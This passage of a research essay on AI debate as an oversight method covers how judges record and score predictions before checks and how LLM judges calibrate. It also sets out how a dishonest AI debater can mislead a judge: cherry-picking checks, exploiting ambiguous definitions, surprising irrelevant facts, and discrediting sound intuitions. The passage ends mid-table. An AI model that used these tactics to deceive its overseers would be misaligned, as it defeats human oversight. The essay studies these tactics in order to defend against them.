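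The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted the earlier answer, the model changed its answer 39% of the time if it could see the earlier one and 85% of the time if it couldn't. Seeing its own answer made the model about 21 percentage points more confident in it. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

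The model did more than copy its earlier answers. In a much easier task, saying which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it about three quarters of the time but otherwise kept it, even though it was obviously wrong. The correction rate is encouraging for checks whose results are easy to interpret.

When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, it overreacted to contrary advice. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have, given the advice's stated accuracy, and its confidence in the earlier answer ended up 30 percentage points too low on average. When it could see the answer, its confidence ended up only 9 points too high, because the overreaction partly offset its bias toward that answer. A judge that can't see its earlier verdict might accept the executor's result more readily, but it might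 also give in too easily when a dishonest debater explains the result away.

One compromise is to hide the judge's current verdict only while the judge assesses the evidence. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps a running probability and a summary of the evidence so far, and removes the probability before the model estimates how likely a new piece of evidence is. In a debate, the judge could estimate how likely each possible result of the check would be if each debater were right, without seeing which debater it currently favored.

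Researchers can get a prediction from an AI judge even after the debate is over, by giving a fresh copy of the judge only the part of the debate that came before the check. The copy's prediction carries no risk of hindsight bias, whereas a person who has seen the result can't go back to not knowing it. If the prediction is only for an audit, the judge that gives the verdict never needs to see it, so the prediction can't anchor the verdict. The judge itself has to predict first only if doing so improves its verdict, which nobody has yet shown.

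## How should the judge's predictions be recorded and scored?

If the judge records only a guess, such as "50 wins", an auditor can see whether the guess was right, but not how confident the judge was or how far the result should have moved the verdict. Both of those require probabilities. Nobody has tested a recording format for prediction-first checks, so the format below is a proposal based on probability theory and on research into how people and AI models state and revise probabilities.

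### What to write down

Suppose the honest debater argues that closing a certain road would shorten everyone's drive. This can happen when so many drivers use a shortcut that they slow one another down, but the claim sounds wrong, and the judge doubts it. The debaters agree to simulate the city's traffic with and without the road to see whether closing it shortens drives.

Before the run, the judge would record:

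1. The current verdict, as a probability. The judge gives the honest debater's answer 0.2.
2. A probability for each possible result. With two possible results one number is enough, because the two must add up to 1.
3. The probability of each result if each debater is right. The judge thinks the simulation would show shorter drives with probability 0.9 if closing the road really would shorten them, and with probability 0.2 if it wouldn't.

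The numbers in the third entry are 0.9 and 0.2, rather than 1 and 0, because the traffic model could be wrong in either direction. Dividing 0.9 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5, so the judge has said beforehand that shorter drives in the simulation would be fairly good evidence for the honest debater. The judge should make the prediction before estimating these two numbers, because otherwise the judge may calculate the prediction from them instead of reporting an intuition.

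After the check runs, the judge would give two verdicts, one as soon as the result appears and another after the debaters have interpreted it. One judge might go from 0.2 to 0.5 on seeing the result, then back to 0.25 after the dishonest debater explains it away. Another might move only from 0.2 to 0.25 on seeing the result and stay there. If only the second verdict were recorded, an auditor couldn't tell these judges apart.

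Software should lock and time-stamp each prediction, and the executor should log when the run began and ended. The time stamps prove that the prediction came before the result, which rules out hindsight bias. They also show how long the judge took, and a prediction made in two seconds is probably a guess. For an AI judge, the log should include the exact text the model received, so that an auditor can confirm that the result wasn't in it.

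In the reading-comprehension debates run by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the judge's current probabilities every round and respond to the judge's doubts. Showing them the judge's prediction before the check is run would be riskier, because the dishonest debater could object to the check only when the result was likely to surprise the judge. It seems safer to reveal the prediction together with the result. If the prediction was wrong, the honest debater can then explain why, although the dishonest debater also learns what the judge expected.

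The number of results on the list can also change the judge's answers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked 101 people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. People who only had to divide their probability between ranking first and not ranking first gave an average of 38%. People who had to give a probability for each of the four ranks gave first place 22%, though both groups had the same incentive to be accurate. Zihlmann models the answers as a mixture of what people believe and an equal split between the options:

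reported probability = (1 − *α*) × belief + *α* × equal split.

The equal split is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The answers differed by 16 percentage points and the equal splits by 25, so *α* is 16/25, or 0.64. Undoing the mixture gives an underlying belief of about 17% in both groups. Since the true average must be 25%, people who had looked overconfident in the two-option version were underconfident.

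In the road debate, adding "no change" as a third result would probably lower the probability the judge gives to "shorter", even if the judge thought no change was very unlikely. Auditors should therefore compare predictions only between checks that list the same number of results, or vary the number of results at random and correct for it as Zihlmann does.

### Do the numbers fit together?

The judge's verdict and the two conditional probabilities imply a prediction. The probability that the honest debater is right and the simulation shows shorter drives is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that the honest debater is wrong and the simulation mistakenly shows shorter drives is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The implied probability that the simulation will show shorter drives is the sum, 0.34.

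Suppose the judge had written 0.1 instead. That number would be inconsistent with the others whatever the verdict, because even a judge who was certain that the honest debater was wrong should give a probability of 0.2 that the simulation will show shorter drives. Perhaps the judge forgot that the simulation could be mistaken, or answered the question about the road instead of the one about the simulation. The software could flag the mismatch before the run, let the judge revise, and keep both versions on record.

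The simulation then shows shorter drives. Of the 0.34 that the judge should have given this result, 0.18 came from the possibility that the honest debater is right, so the new verdict should be

0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

If the simulation had shown no improvement, the verdict should have dropped to 0.02 / 0.66, or about 0.03. The two verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.2, so a coherent judge can't expect the check to favor either side.

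A judge who ends at 0.25 has under-reacted. The odds on the honest answer rose from 1:4 to 1:3, a factor of 1.33, but by the judge's own numbers they should have risen by a factor of 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the judge moved about a fifth of the required distance. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same test to AI models in games with hidden information, checking whether the change in the log odds equals the log of the likelihood ratio.

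The auditor shouldn't simply replace 0.25 with 0.53, because the judge may have a good reason for the lower number. Someone might have noticed after the run that the simulation left out trucks, in which case 0.9 and 0.2 no longer describe the check. The judge may also have picked those two numbers carelessly. Either way, the auditor can ask about the mismatch.

### Verdicts move too little and forecasts too much

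Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people react differently to the same evidence depending on which question they are asked. Participants saw the monthly stock price growth of an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, with random variation. Participants gave the probability that the firm was good in one task and forecast its growth for the next month in the other.

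The two answers should have been the same number. For example, a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But when participants inferred what kind of firm it was, they under-reacted to the evidence in 61% of their answers and over-reacted in 24%. When they revised forecasts, they under-reacted in 40% and over-reacted in 54%.

Participants seem to have used different shortcuts for the inferences and the forecasts. In 30% of the inferences, they didn't change their original probability. In 20% of the forecasts, they answered exactly 100 or 0, as though they were certain from one month's growth which kind of firm it was. In another 12%, they repeated the growth they had seen.

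A verdict is an inference about what lies behind the evidence, so these results suggest that judges will often move their verdicts too little. Predicting the result of a second check is a forecast, and judges may overshoot. Suppose the debaters next try a second, independently built traffic model that the judge considers as reliable as the first. If the judge's verdict is 0.53, the judge should predict with probability 0.57 that the second model will show shorter drives. A judge like Fan and colleagues' participants might leave the verdict at 0.25 and still predict 0.9 for the second model, although a verdict of 0.25 implies only about 0.38.

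This is an extrapolation from a task with no debaters, and it doesn't apply to the first prediction, which the judge makes before seeing any result. It is still a reason to record verdicts as well as predictions, since someone who saw only the judge's forecasts could conclude that the judge had taken in the evidence when the verdict had hardly changed. Asking the two questions side by side may not fix the problem, because when Fan and colleagues showed some participants their own inferences while they made the matching forecasts, the gap between the two barely shrank.

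Some of the apparent under-reaction may also come from how people report probabilities. If judges pull every answer toward an equal split, as in Zihlmann's model, a judge who correctly believes 0.9 will report a lower number and look too cautious. People also sometimes update better than this. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) revisits an earlier study in which people gave their initial beliefs, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and their final beliefs. The final beliefs were fairly close to what the first two implied.

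AI judges may instead update too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models searching biochemical datasets for the best candidate over-reacted to the first data they saw and largely discarded their earlier beliefs. Their later updates were better calibrated.

### Getting a probability from an AI judge

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a number. Researchers can also ask the judge the same question many times and count the answers, or read the probability it assigns to each possible next word or symbol (a token). These methods can give very different numbers.

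Models often state extreme probabilities, which is a problem for a prediction-first check because a judge who starts at 100% cannot go higher. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how AI models' stated probabilities changed after they read one new sentence. In all 15 formally tested setups, the models moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points.

Jhang also asked the models for five possible estimates, each with a weight, and averaged them. This reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every setup, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But the averaged answers usually responded less to the new sentence, by as much as 13.7 points in one setup.

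In 13 of the 15 setups, models updated 2 to 9 points less when the prompt introduced new information with "someone said" than when it presented the information as something they had learned. An AI judge should therefore receive the result of a check directly from the executor, not through a debater's account.

Repeated sampling estimates the judge's confidence without relying on the model's ability to put a number on it. If 7 of 20 fresh copies of the judge predict shorter drives, the estimated probability of shorter drives is 0.35. But this measures how consistent the model is, so a wrong intuition shared by all 20 copies will look like complete confidence.

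Token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt, although they look more objective than stated probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the probability that five small open models gave to the same answers in different contexts. It averaged 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answers, but only 0.149 after the question alone. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change of context reversed which looked better calibrated, stated or token probabilities.

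The evidence is mixed on whether stated probabilities or token probabilities are better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites research in which the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning usually did worse than their token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the opposite for AI judges, whose task is closer to judging a debate. Across 490 pairs of answers, the judges' stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 percentage points and their token probabilities by 27. Token probabilities above 80% that the first answer would win averaged 98%, but the first answer won only 61% of those comparisons.

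For now, the best default seems to be asking an AI judge to state its probabilities, ideally averaging the answers from several fresh copies of the judge. Whichever method the researchers choose, they should keep it and the prompt fixed, because changing either could make the judge appear to have changed when it hasn't.

The protocol's designers also have to decide whether the judge gives all its probabilities in one chat or in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether models give sets of probabilities that would guarantee a loss if used for betting. For example, a judge that gives 0.6 to shorter drives and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.10 for two bets that together always return 1. The paper runs this test within one chat and across separate chats. A judge that remembers its earlier answers can make later ones agree with them, so separate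 chats are the harder test of whether the model has a stable opinion.

Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they don't reason before answering, but come close to following it when they can reason and run code. An AI judge that can do both could probably avoid the arithmetic error of stopping at 0.25. It could still start with poor estimates of 0.9 and 0.2, which correct arithmetic would not fix.

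### Two scoring rules

The Brier rule penalizes a prediction by the square of its error. If *p* is the probability the judge gave to shorter drives, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² when the simulation shows them and *p*² when it doesn't. Some writers add up the squared errors for both results, which doubles every penalty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the actual result.

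| Prediction of shorter drives | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.436 | 1.08 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 nats |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that judges expect the lowest penalty when they report what they really believe. To prove this for the Brier rule, suppose the judge believes the probability is *q* but writes *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

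The last term of the expected penalty depends only on the judge's belief, so the judge can't change it by writing a different number. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when the written number matches that belief and positive otherwise, so the judge expects the lowest penalty from reporting honestly. For example, a judge who believes the probability is 0.34 expects a penalty of 0.224 for writing 0.34 and 0.282 for writing 0.1.

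Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the size of the error rather than its square, a judge who believed 0.34 would expect a penalty of 0.34 + 0.32*p* for reporting *p*. The judge would do best by reporting 0, and judges would learn to round their predictions to 0 or 1.

In practice, the two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat certainty. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the judge gave zero probability to what happened. This would come up often with some AI judges. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 99% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from a Claude model were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses.

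Setting a minimum probability avoids infinite penalties under the logarithmic rule, but the choice of minimum can then greatly affect the score. With a minimum of one in a million, a single confident mistake receives a penalty of 13.8 nats, about 13 times the penalty for the judge's prediction of 0.34. The Brier rule is probably safer when there are few checks.

### How Michael and colleagues scored their judges

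Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after asking for two extra rounds would score −0.25. A judge who gave each answer 0.5 at the start would score −1. Michael and colleagues prove that this rule is proper. Judges received hourly pay regardless of their scores, but the scores decided their place on a leaderboard. The screen showed them, for each answer, the score they would get if it was correct.

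The penalty for extra rounds was meant to stop judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story. It was small enough that a judge who was 90% confident should continue if another round would raise that to 92%. Even so, in 25% of the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of reading more also deterred judges from continuing, which the researchers hadn't allowed for.

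Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, −1.24 with human consultants, −1.20 with AI debaters and −1.16 with AI consultants. In the last three conditions, they would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start, even though their accuracy was well above 50%. The low scores came from the penalty for extra rounds and from confident mistakes, which a simple count of right and wrong verdicts doesn't show.

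Showing judges their possible scores on screen may not have been ideal. Zihlmann cites research by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which giving people information about the incentives pulled their stated probabilities toward the middle. It may be better to tell judges that honest answers earn the best expected score and leave out the details.

### Tracking and weighting judges

Michael and colleagues could score verdicts because they already knew the right answers, but when people use debate to settle a real question, nobody knows the answer yet. The most useful thing about recording the judge's predictions may be that they can be scored even if the correct answer never becomes clear, because the result of a check is known within minutes.

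Measuring a judge's calibration takes many predictions. If a judge assigns shorter drives a probability of 0.34 and the check then finds shorter drives, the judge hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because results with that probability should occur about a third of the time. If a judge repeatedly assigns 0.34 to results that occur half the time, an auditor needs about 40 predictions before the difference clearly exceeds what chance would produce.

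Enough predictions can reveal a judge's specific weaknesses. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges were somewhat underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. When they were at least 95% confident in a verdict, they were right 88% of the time.

Predictions from debates will make judges look worse at predicting than they generally are, because an honest debater has a strong incentive to pick checks that the judge will get wrong. A judge with excellent general intuition about traffic could still mispredict most of the checks the debaters choose. To measure calibration fairly, the researchers would have to also include checks that neither debater chose.

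If several judges rule on the same question, whoever runs the debate could give more weight to those who predict well. The judges would need to predict the same checks, since some results are harder to predict than others. The *q*(1 − *q*) term in the expected Brier penalty is as high as 0.25 for a result that could go either way and close to zero for an obvious one. It would also make sense to score each subject separately, because someone who understands buoyancy may know nothing about traffic.

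Weighting judges this way assumes that people who predict results well also reach better verdicts, which nobody has tested. A judge might predict simulation results accurately and still misunderstand what they imply about real roads. Once the scores have consequences, judges who can see the debaters' predictions will also have more reason to copy them. A leaderboard distorts predictions further, because someone in tenth place who wants to finish first may do better by gambling on extreme predictions, even under a proper scoring rule.

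### Rewarding the debaters

Debaters should not be rewarded for surprising the judge, even though a surprising result may help to correct the judge, because they would learn to collect trivia. Suppose a debater's reward equaled the judge's logarithmic penalty. The traffic simulation would earn 1.08 nats. A trick question about an obscure street name would earn 3.00 nats if the judge had given the right answer only a 5% chance. Yet the street name is just as likely whichever debater is right, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the verdict at 0.2.

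For the same reason, a wrong prediction shouldn't decide the debate by itself. How far the verdict should move depends on the likelihood ratio, not on how wrong the judge was. A surprising result can even favor the side the judge already believed. Suppose a result has a 5% chance if the honest debater is right and a 10% chance if the dishonest debater is right. A judge whose verdict on the honest answer starts at 0.2 should give the result a 9% chance, so seeing it will be more surprising than the traffic simulation was. But the result should lower that verdict to about 0.11.

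Michael and colleagues scored each debater on the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a check benefits a debater only if it raises that probability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more a debater scores by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In the road debate, the judge gave the true answer a probability of 0.2 before the check, so a debater would score 1.39 nats less by arguing for it. If the check raised that probability to 0.53, arguing for the true answer would score 0.12 nats more.

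Another idea is to reward debaters for changing the judge's mind. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, traces it to Katja Grace's proposal "How to buy a truth from a liar", which would reward a liar whenever their information changes your opinion. Paul Christiano concluded that it wouldn't work, because a liar who plans ahead could earn more by splitting the information into tiny pieces. A debater with evidence on both sides could also release it in an order that repeatedly reverses the judge's verdict, earning a reward each time.

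### Predicting what the judge will think

Hubinger's proposal resembles Grace's but adds a second AI model, which predicts what the judge will eventually believe. An adversary then looks for an argument that will move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor tries again, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. Hubinger compares the prediction to a market price that a trader can profit by moving. Once no argument moves the prediction, it should already reflect every argument the judge could hear.

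In the road debate, the predictor might first predict that the judge will end up at 0.2. The adversary then presents the simulation, the judge moves to 0.53, and the predictor learns to predict 0.53 from the start. After training, people would keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The adversary must optimize only its immediate reward, or it will ration its information as Grace's liar would. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops the idea for groups of language models.

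In Hubinger's market making, the predictor is scored on how well it forecasts the judge's belief. If the judge would keep believing that closing the road can't help, whatever anyone said, a forecast of that false belief would get a perfect score. One commenter raised the concern that a judge may stop changing their mind without being right. In a prediction-first check, the judge is instead scored on forecasting the output of a simulation, which doesn't depend on what the judge believes.

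### When a debater supplies the probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the estimator, who is one of the debaters, assigns a probability to each of the prover's subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, human judgment settles whether the remaining subclaim is true. If the prover said an estimate *p* was too low, it gains 1 − *p* when the subclaim is true and loses *p* when it is false. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

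This has much the same effect as a proper scoring rule. If the estimator states probability *p* for a subclaim that is true with probability *q*, a prover who says "too low" gains *q* − *p* on average. An estimator who states 0.1 when the right number is 0.34 loses 0.24 on average to a prover who notices, and can avoid an expected loss only by stating 0.34. Earlier rounds have similar payments for inconsistencies between one round's estimates and the next. The payments grow from round to round, so a prover who has told the truth throughout can recover its earlier losses once the estimator or the human judge contradicts a false estimate.

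An honest prover still needs a stable argument, one that survives small errors. The current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original definition of stability. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), objected that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. She didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

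*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has the same requirement but without the probabilities. The opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim at random to debate further. Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when in fact most don't. A paper picked at random from those it lists as supportive then has at least a one-in-four chance of being misdescribed. If the first debater instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority, and the opponent wins by pointing this out.

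Neither method records what the judge expected, so neither can show that the judge's intuition was wrong. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if people always rated unpleasant claims as improbable. The estimator would have to either match the biased judgments, which may contradict one another, or be consistent but disagree with the judge. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and can make such methods unsafe.

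If a program or a measurement could settle the last subclaim, the executor could replace the human judgment, as in doubly-efficient debate. If the judge recorded a prediction before each check, comparing the predictions with the results would show how often the judge would have rewarded the wrong debater.

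## How could a dishonest debater misuse the checks, and which rules limit this?

Checks can make verdicts worse even when nobody tries to misuse them. The clearest evidence comes from the 2026 experiment *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, in which judges could question a truthful source about invented worlds.

### When a few checks did harm

The researcher used an AI model to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, and prepared 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated each question three times.

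The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and it couldn't read the description. It could ask a limited number of questions to another copy of the larger model, which had the description and was told to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39.

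| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

The researcher then read the debates in which asking questions had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. With the larger judge, most of these involved misleading denials, such as the answer about the penalty paid "without dispute". Under its instructions, the source should have answered "not addressed".

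With the smaller judge, about 80% of cases involved a true but irrelevant fact that the judge took as support for the dishonest debater. For example, a judge might confirm that a rival state kept control of some mountain passes and conclude that a blockade had worked, although control of the passes doesn't show whose economy gained.

The larger judge had little to gain from asking questions, because it got only six debates wrong without them. The answers could correct at most those six verdicts, but could make 312 correct ones wrong. The larger judge also had no intuitions about invented continents, so the experiment doesn't show whether checks help when the truth sounds wrong. The smaller judge's increase with one question could easily be chance, but its increase with two is harder to attribute to chance.

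With 20 questions, the dishonest debater lost all 39 debates, which is an encouraging but weak result. If its true win rate were 1.9%, the same as with no questions, it would lose all 39 almost half the time. The researcher suspected that the misleading denials were mostly a flaw in the experiment's design, and hoped that more capable judges would be less swayed by irrelevant facts. But people also misread fact checks and can start trusting someone who has said something true.

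The judges chose the questions, and the debaters were only trying to argue well. A debater who chose checks to mislead could presumably do more damage. The rules proposed below might limit that damage, but nobody has tested them in AI debates.

### A surprising result that proves nothing

Suppose a city switched off the traffic lights at 20 junctions, and the question is whether accidents there rose or fell. The honest debater argues that they fell, because drivers slow down when they have to watch out for one another. The judge finds this hard to believe.

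The dishonest debater proposes checking how many drivers the city fined last year for running red lights. The judge predicts 5,000, and the answer is 40,000. The shocked judge starts to picture reckless drivers everywhere and becomes surer that accidents rose, even though the number of fines is the same whichever debater is right.

One remedy is to run a check only if the debaters record different predictions. If both know the number of fines, they will both write 40,000 and the check won't go ahead. But if the honest debater doesn't know the number, the predictions will differ for that reason alone and the check will go ahead. Each debater should therefore also explain in a sentence how its prediction follows from its answer to the debate question, which neither could do for the fines.

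This rule would probably have prevented many of the smaller judge's mistakes, because the debaters had no reason to disagree about irrelevant facts. However, it also excludes undisputed facts that the judge needs, such as the date the lights went off. The debaters could state these facts jointly, without asking for a prediction.

### Ambiguous words and hidden assumptions

If the debaters leave the word "accident" undefined, a dishonest debater can choose its meaning after seeing the numbers. Suppose that after the lights went off, minor collisions rose from 100 to 130 a year while accidents with injuries fell from 40 to 20. A program that counts all accidents would show a rise from 140 to 150, while one that counts only accidents with injuries would show that they halved.

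The debaters should therefore define the word when they agree on the linking claim. They should also agree on what to do if the check can't settle the question, so that nobody mistakes missing information for a "no". This takes time and may turn the debate into an argument about definitions, though that argument could still be useful if the judge discovers that the two sides have been answering different questions.

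Agreed wording doesn't help when the executor makes mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate rule for this problem. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against it. Bob may rewrite the answers to a small share of the possible questions, up to a fixed limit, so Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on just a few answers. The drawback here is that the rule would stop an honest debater from winning with a single decisive check.

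An unreliable check can also make it pointless to listen to the person being checked. *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) studies a decision maker who can test an interested party's statements only against an imperfect signal. Depending on how the signal is related to what the party knows, hearing the statements may help the decision maker or may be no better than looking at the signal alone.

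A check can also mislead because of an assumption in its design. Suppose roadworks closed several of the junctions for much of the year before the lights went off. There were unusually few accidents that year, so comparing it with the next year shows a rise. The honest debater should be able to ask for the same program to be rerun with an earlier year as the baseline. If the rise disappears, the judge knows not to rely on the first result.

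But a dishonest debater can use reruns too. If the program has five settings with two reasonable values each, there are 32 versions of it, and one of them may well make a sound result disappear. Limiting each side to one or two reruns, and requiring a reason before each, would help, but some bad assumptions would then go unchallenged.

### Making the judge distrust a sound intuition

A dishonest debater can also use a fair and accurate check to discredit a judge who is right about the question. Suppose the debate is about a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host opens a door at random and happens to reveal a goat. Switching then wins only half the time, as most people would guess.

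The dishonest debater, arguing for two thirds, asks for a simulation of the ordinary game. The judge predicts 50 wins in 100 and sees 67. The debater then tells the judge to stop trusting their instincts about doors and goats. The judge was wrong about the ordinary game, but the debate is about a different game.

To prevent this, the judge could let a result count only through the linking claim that the debaters stated beforehand. The honest debater could also respond with a counter-check (a further check chosen by the opposing side), which here would simulate the host who opens doors at random.

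The rule has a drawback, because the judge is sometimes right to distrust an intuition after a wrong prediction. But debaters pick checks that they expect the judge to predict wrongly, so it seems safer to let an auditor who can see the judge's predictions across many debates decide which intuitions to distrust.

### Choosing one check out of twenty

Selection is probably the hardest misuse to prevent, because every check can be fair and every result true. Suppose switching off the lights did reduce accidents overall, but accident numbers vary by chance. Each of the 20 junctions has a 5% chance of showing a rise large enough to mislead the judge. A debater who must name a junction before seeing any numbers has only a 5% chance of naming a misleading one. A debater who can look at all 20 first needs just one, and the probability that there is at least one is

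1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The judge should treat these two situations very differently. Suppose each junction would have a 95% chance of showing a large rise if accidents had risen overall, and a 5% chance if they had not. Then a large rise at a junction the debater named without looking favors the dishonest debater by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.

If the debater looked first, the judge learns only that at least one of the 20 junctions showed a rise. This is practically certain if the dishonest debater is right and has a probability of 0.64 if the honest debater is right, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. A judge who started at 50% should then move to 61%, compared with 95% if the debater had not looked first.

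A declared budget would limit this. Each debater would say how many checks it wanted, name them all before the executor ran any, and let the executor publish every result. However, a debater then couldn't use one result to choose the next check, which is often how people find out what went wrong. The budget also works only if the debaters can't get the results any other way. For example, an AI debater that has already read the accident records can choose which junction to name without running a check.

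The right to a counter-check avoids this weakness. If the dishonest debater names the one junction where accidents rose, the honest debater can name one of the other 19 or, better, ask for the total across all 20. But every counter-check takes time, and some sets of possible checks are too large or varied to total.

### What should the judge infer from a missing check?

Economists have studied what to conclude when someone with an interest in your decision chooses which facts you see. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but can't lie. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman conceals is bad, so the salesman's best strategy is to reveal everything.

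The salesman can never make the buyer overestimate the product by concealing facts. The buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if concealment sometimes made the buyer overestimate the product, the buyer would have to underestimate it at other times. But the salesman would reveal the facts whenever the buyer underestimated the product, so no underestimates would remain to balance the overestimates.

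Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts, which is closer to a debate. The salesman presents the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. Suppose the dishonest debater is allowed to show only three of 20 junctions, and accidents at those three rose by 12%, 3% and 1%. The judge should infer that accidents at each of the other 17 rose by at most 1%, and may have fallen.

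This reasoning assumes that the judge can tell when a debater is hiding something. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the argument for full disclosure fails when the listener isn't sure what the speaker knows. A debater who hasn't named a junction may be hiding a bad result or may not know the result. A published list of possible checks would help, since the judge could at least see which ones each debater hadn't chosen.

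People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers weren't skeptical enough about the information they didn't receive unless they got repeated feedback. A debate judge may fail to notice a missing check, so the software could list the checks that each side declined to run.

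Weak evidence for a claim can make a suspicious listener believe the claim less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. For example, if a prosecutor's best evidence is one witness with a circumstantial story, a juror may become less convinced that the defendant is guilty. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested an explanation of this effect with 723 people.

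Participants had to judge whether five hidden sticks, each from 1 to 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each would show the participant one. The "long" contestant won if the participant decided the average was above 5 inches, and the "short" contestant won if the participant decided it was below.

Suppose the contestant arguing for a high average shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is slight evidence for the contestant's claim. But if the contestant has picked the longest of the five sticks, the other four are all 6 inches or less, and they would need to average more than 4.75 inches for the claim to be true.

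About two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The weak stick hardly affected the other participants, who averaged 50.1. The researchers didn't assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the explanation well.

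The effect should usually hurt a dishonest debater, whose best check will often be weak. But it could also hurt an honest debater who offers a modest, less demanding check because their best evidence would take too many resources to check. Letting debaters explain why they chose a check would protect the honest debater, but would also give the dishonest debater a way to make excuses.

The judge can't be sure that a debater has shown its strongest evidence. In the model in *Selected Facts*, the speaker sometimes does best by holding back the strongest fact, so the listener has to allow for the case being stronger than it appears. Barnett and colleagues also note that a speaker might avoid the strongest arguments to seem neutral.

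A debater's choice of counter-check can also reveal information. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) asked students to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. Their imagined opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programs. The students had equally favorable reports on Wednesday's and Thursday's programs but could cite only one. About 69% of the 58 students thought Wednesday's report was the better reply.

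Both reports contain the same amount of information, but answering a result from Tuesday with one from Thursday sounds like an admission that Wednesday's result was unfavorable. A judge might become similarly suspicious if a debater answered a result from a downtown junction with one from a distant suburb.

### Who should choose what to verify?

Glazer and Rubinstein also worked out which debate rules lead to the fewest mistakes. In their model, five equally important facts each favor one of the two debaters, and the debater favored by at least three should win. The debaters know all the facts and can't misstate them, but the judge can hear only two.

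The five facts could turn out in 32 ways. The table shows how many of these lead to a wrong verdict. For the two formats in which both debaters show a fact, the count is for a judge who interprets the facts in the best possible way.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two favorable facts | 10 |
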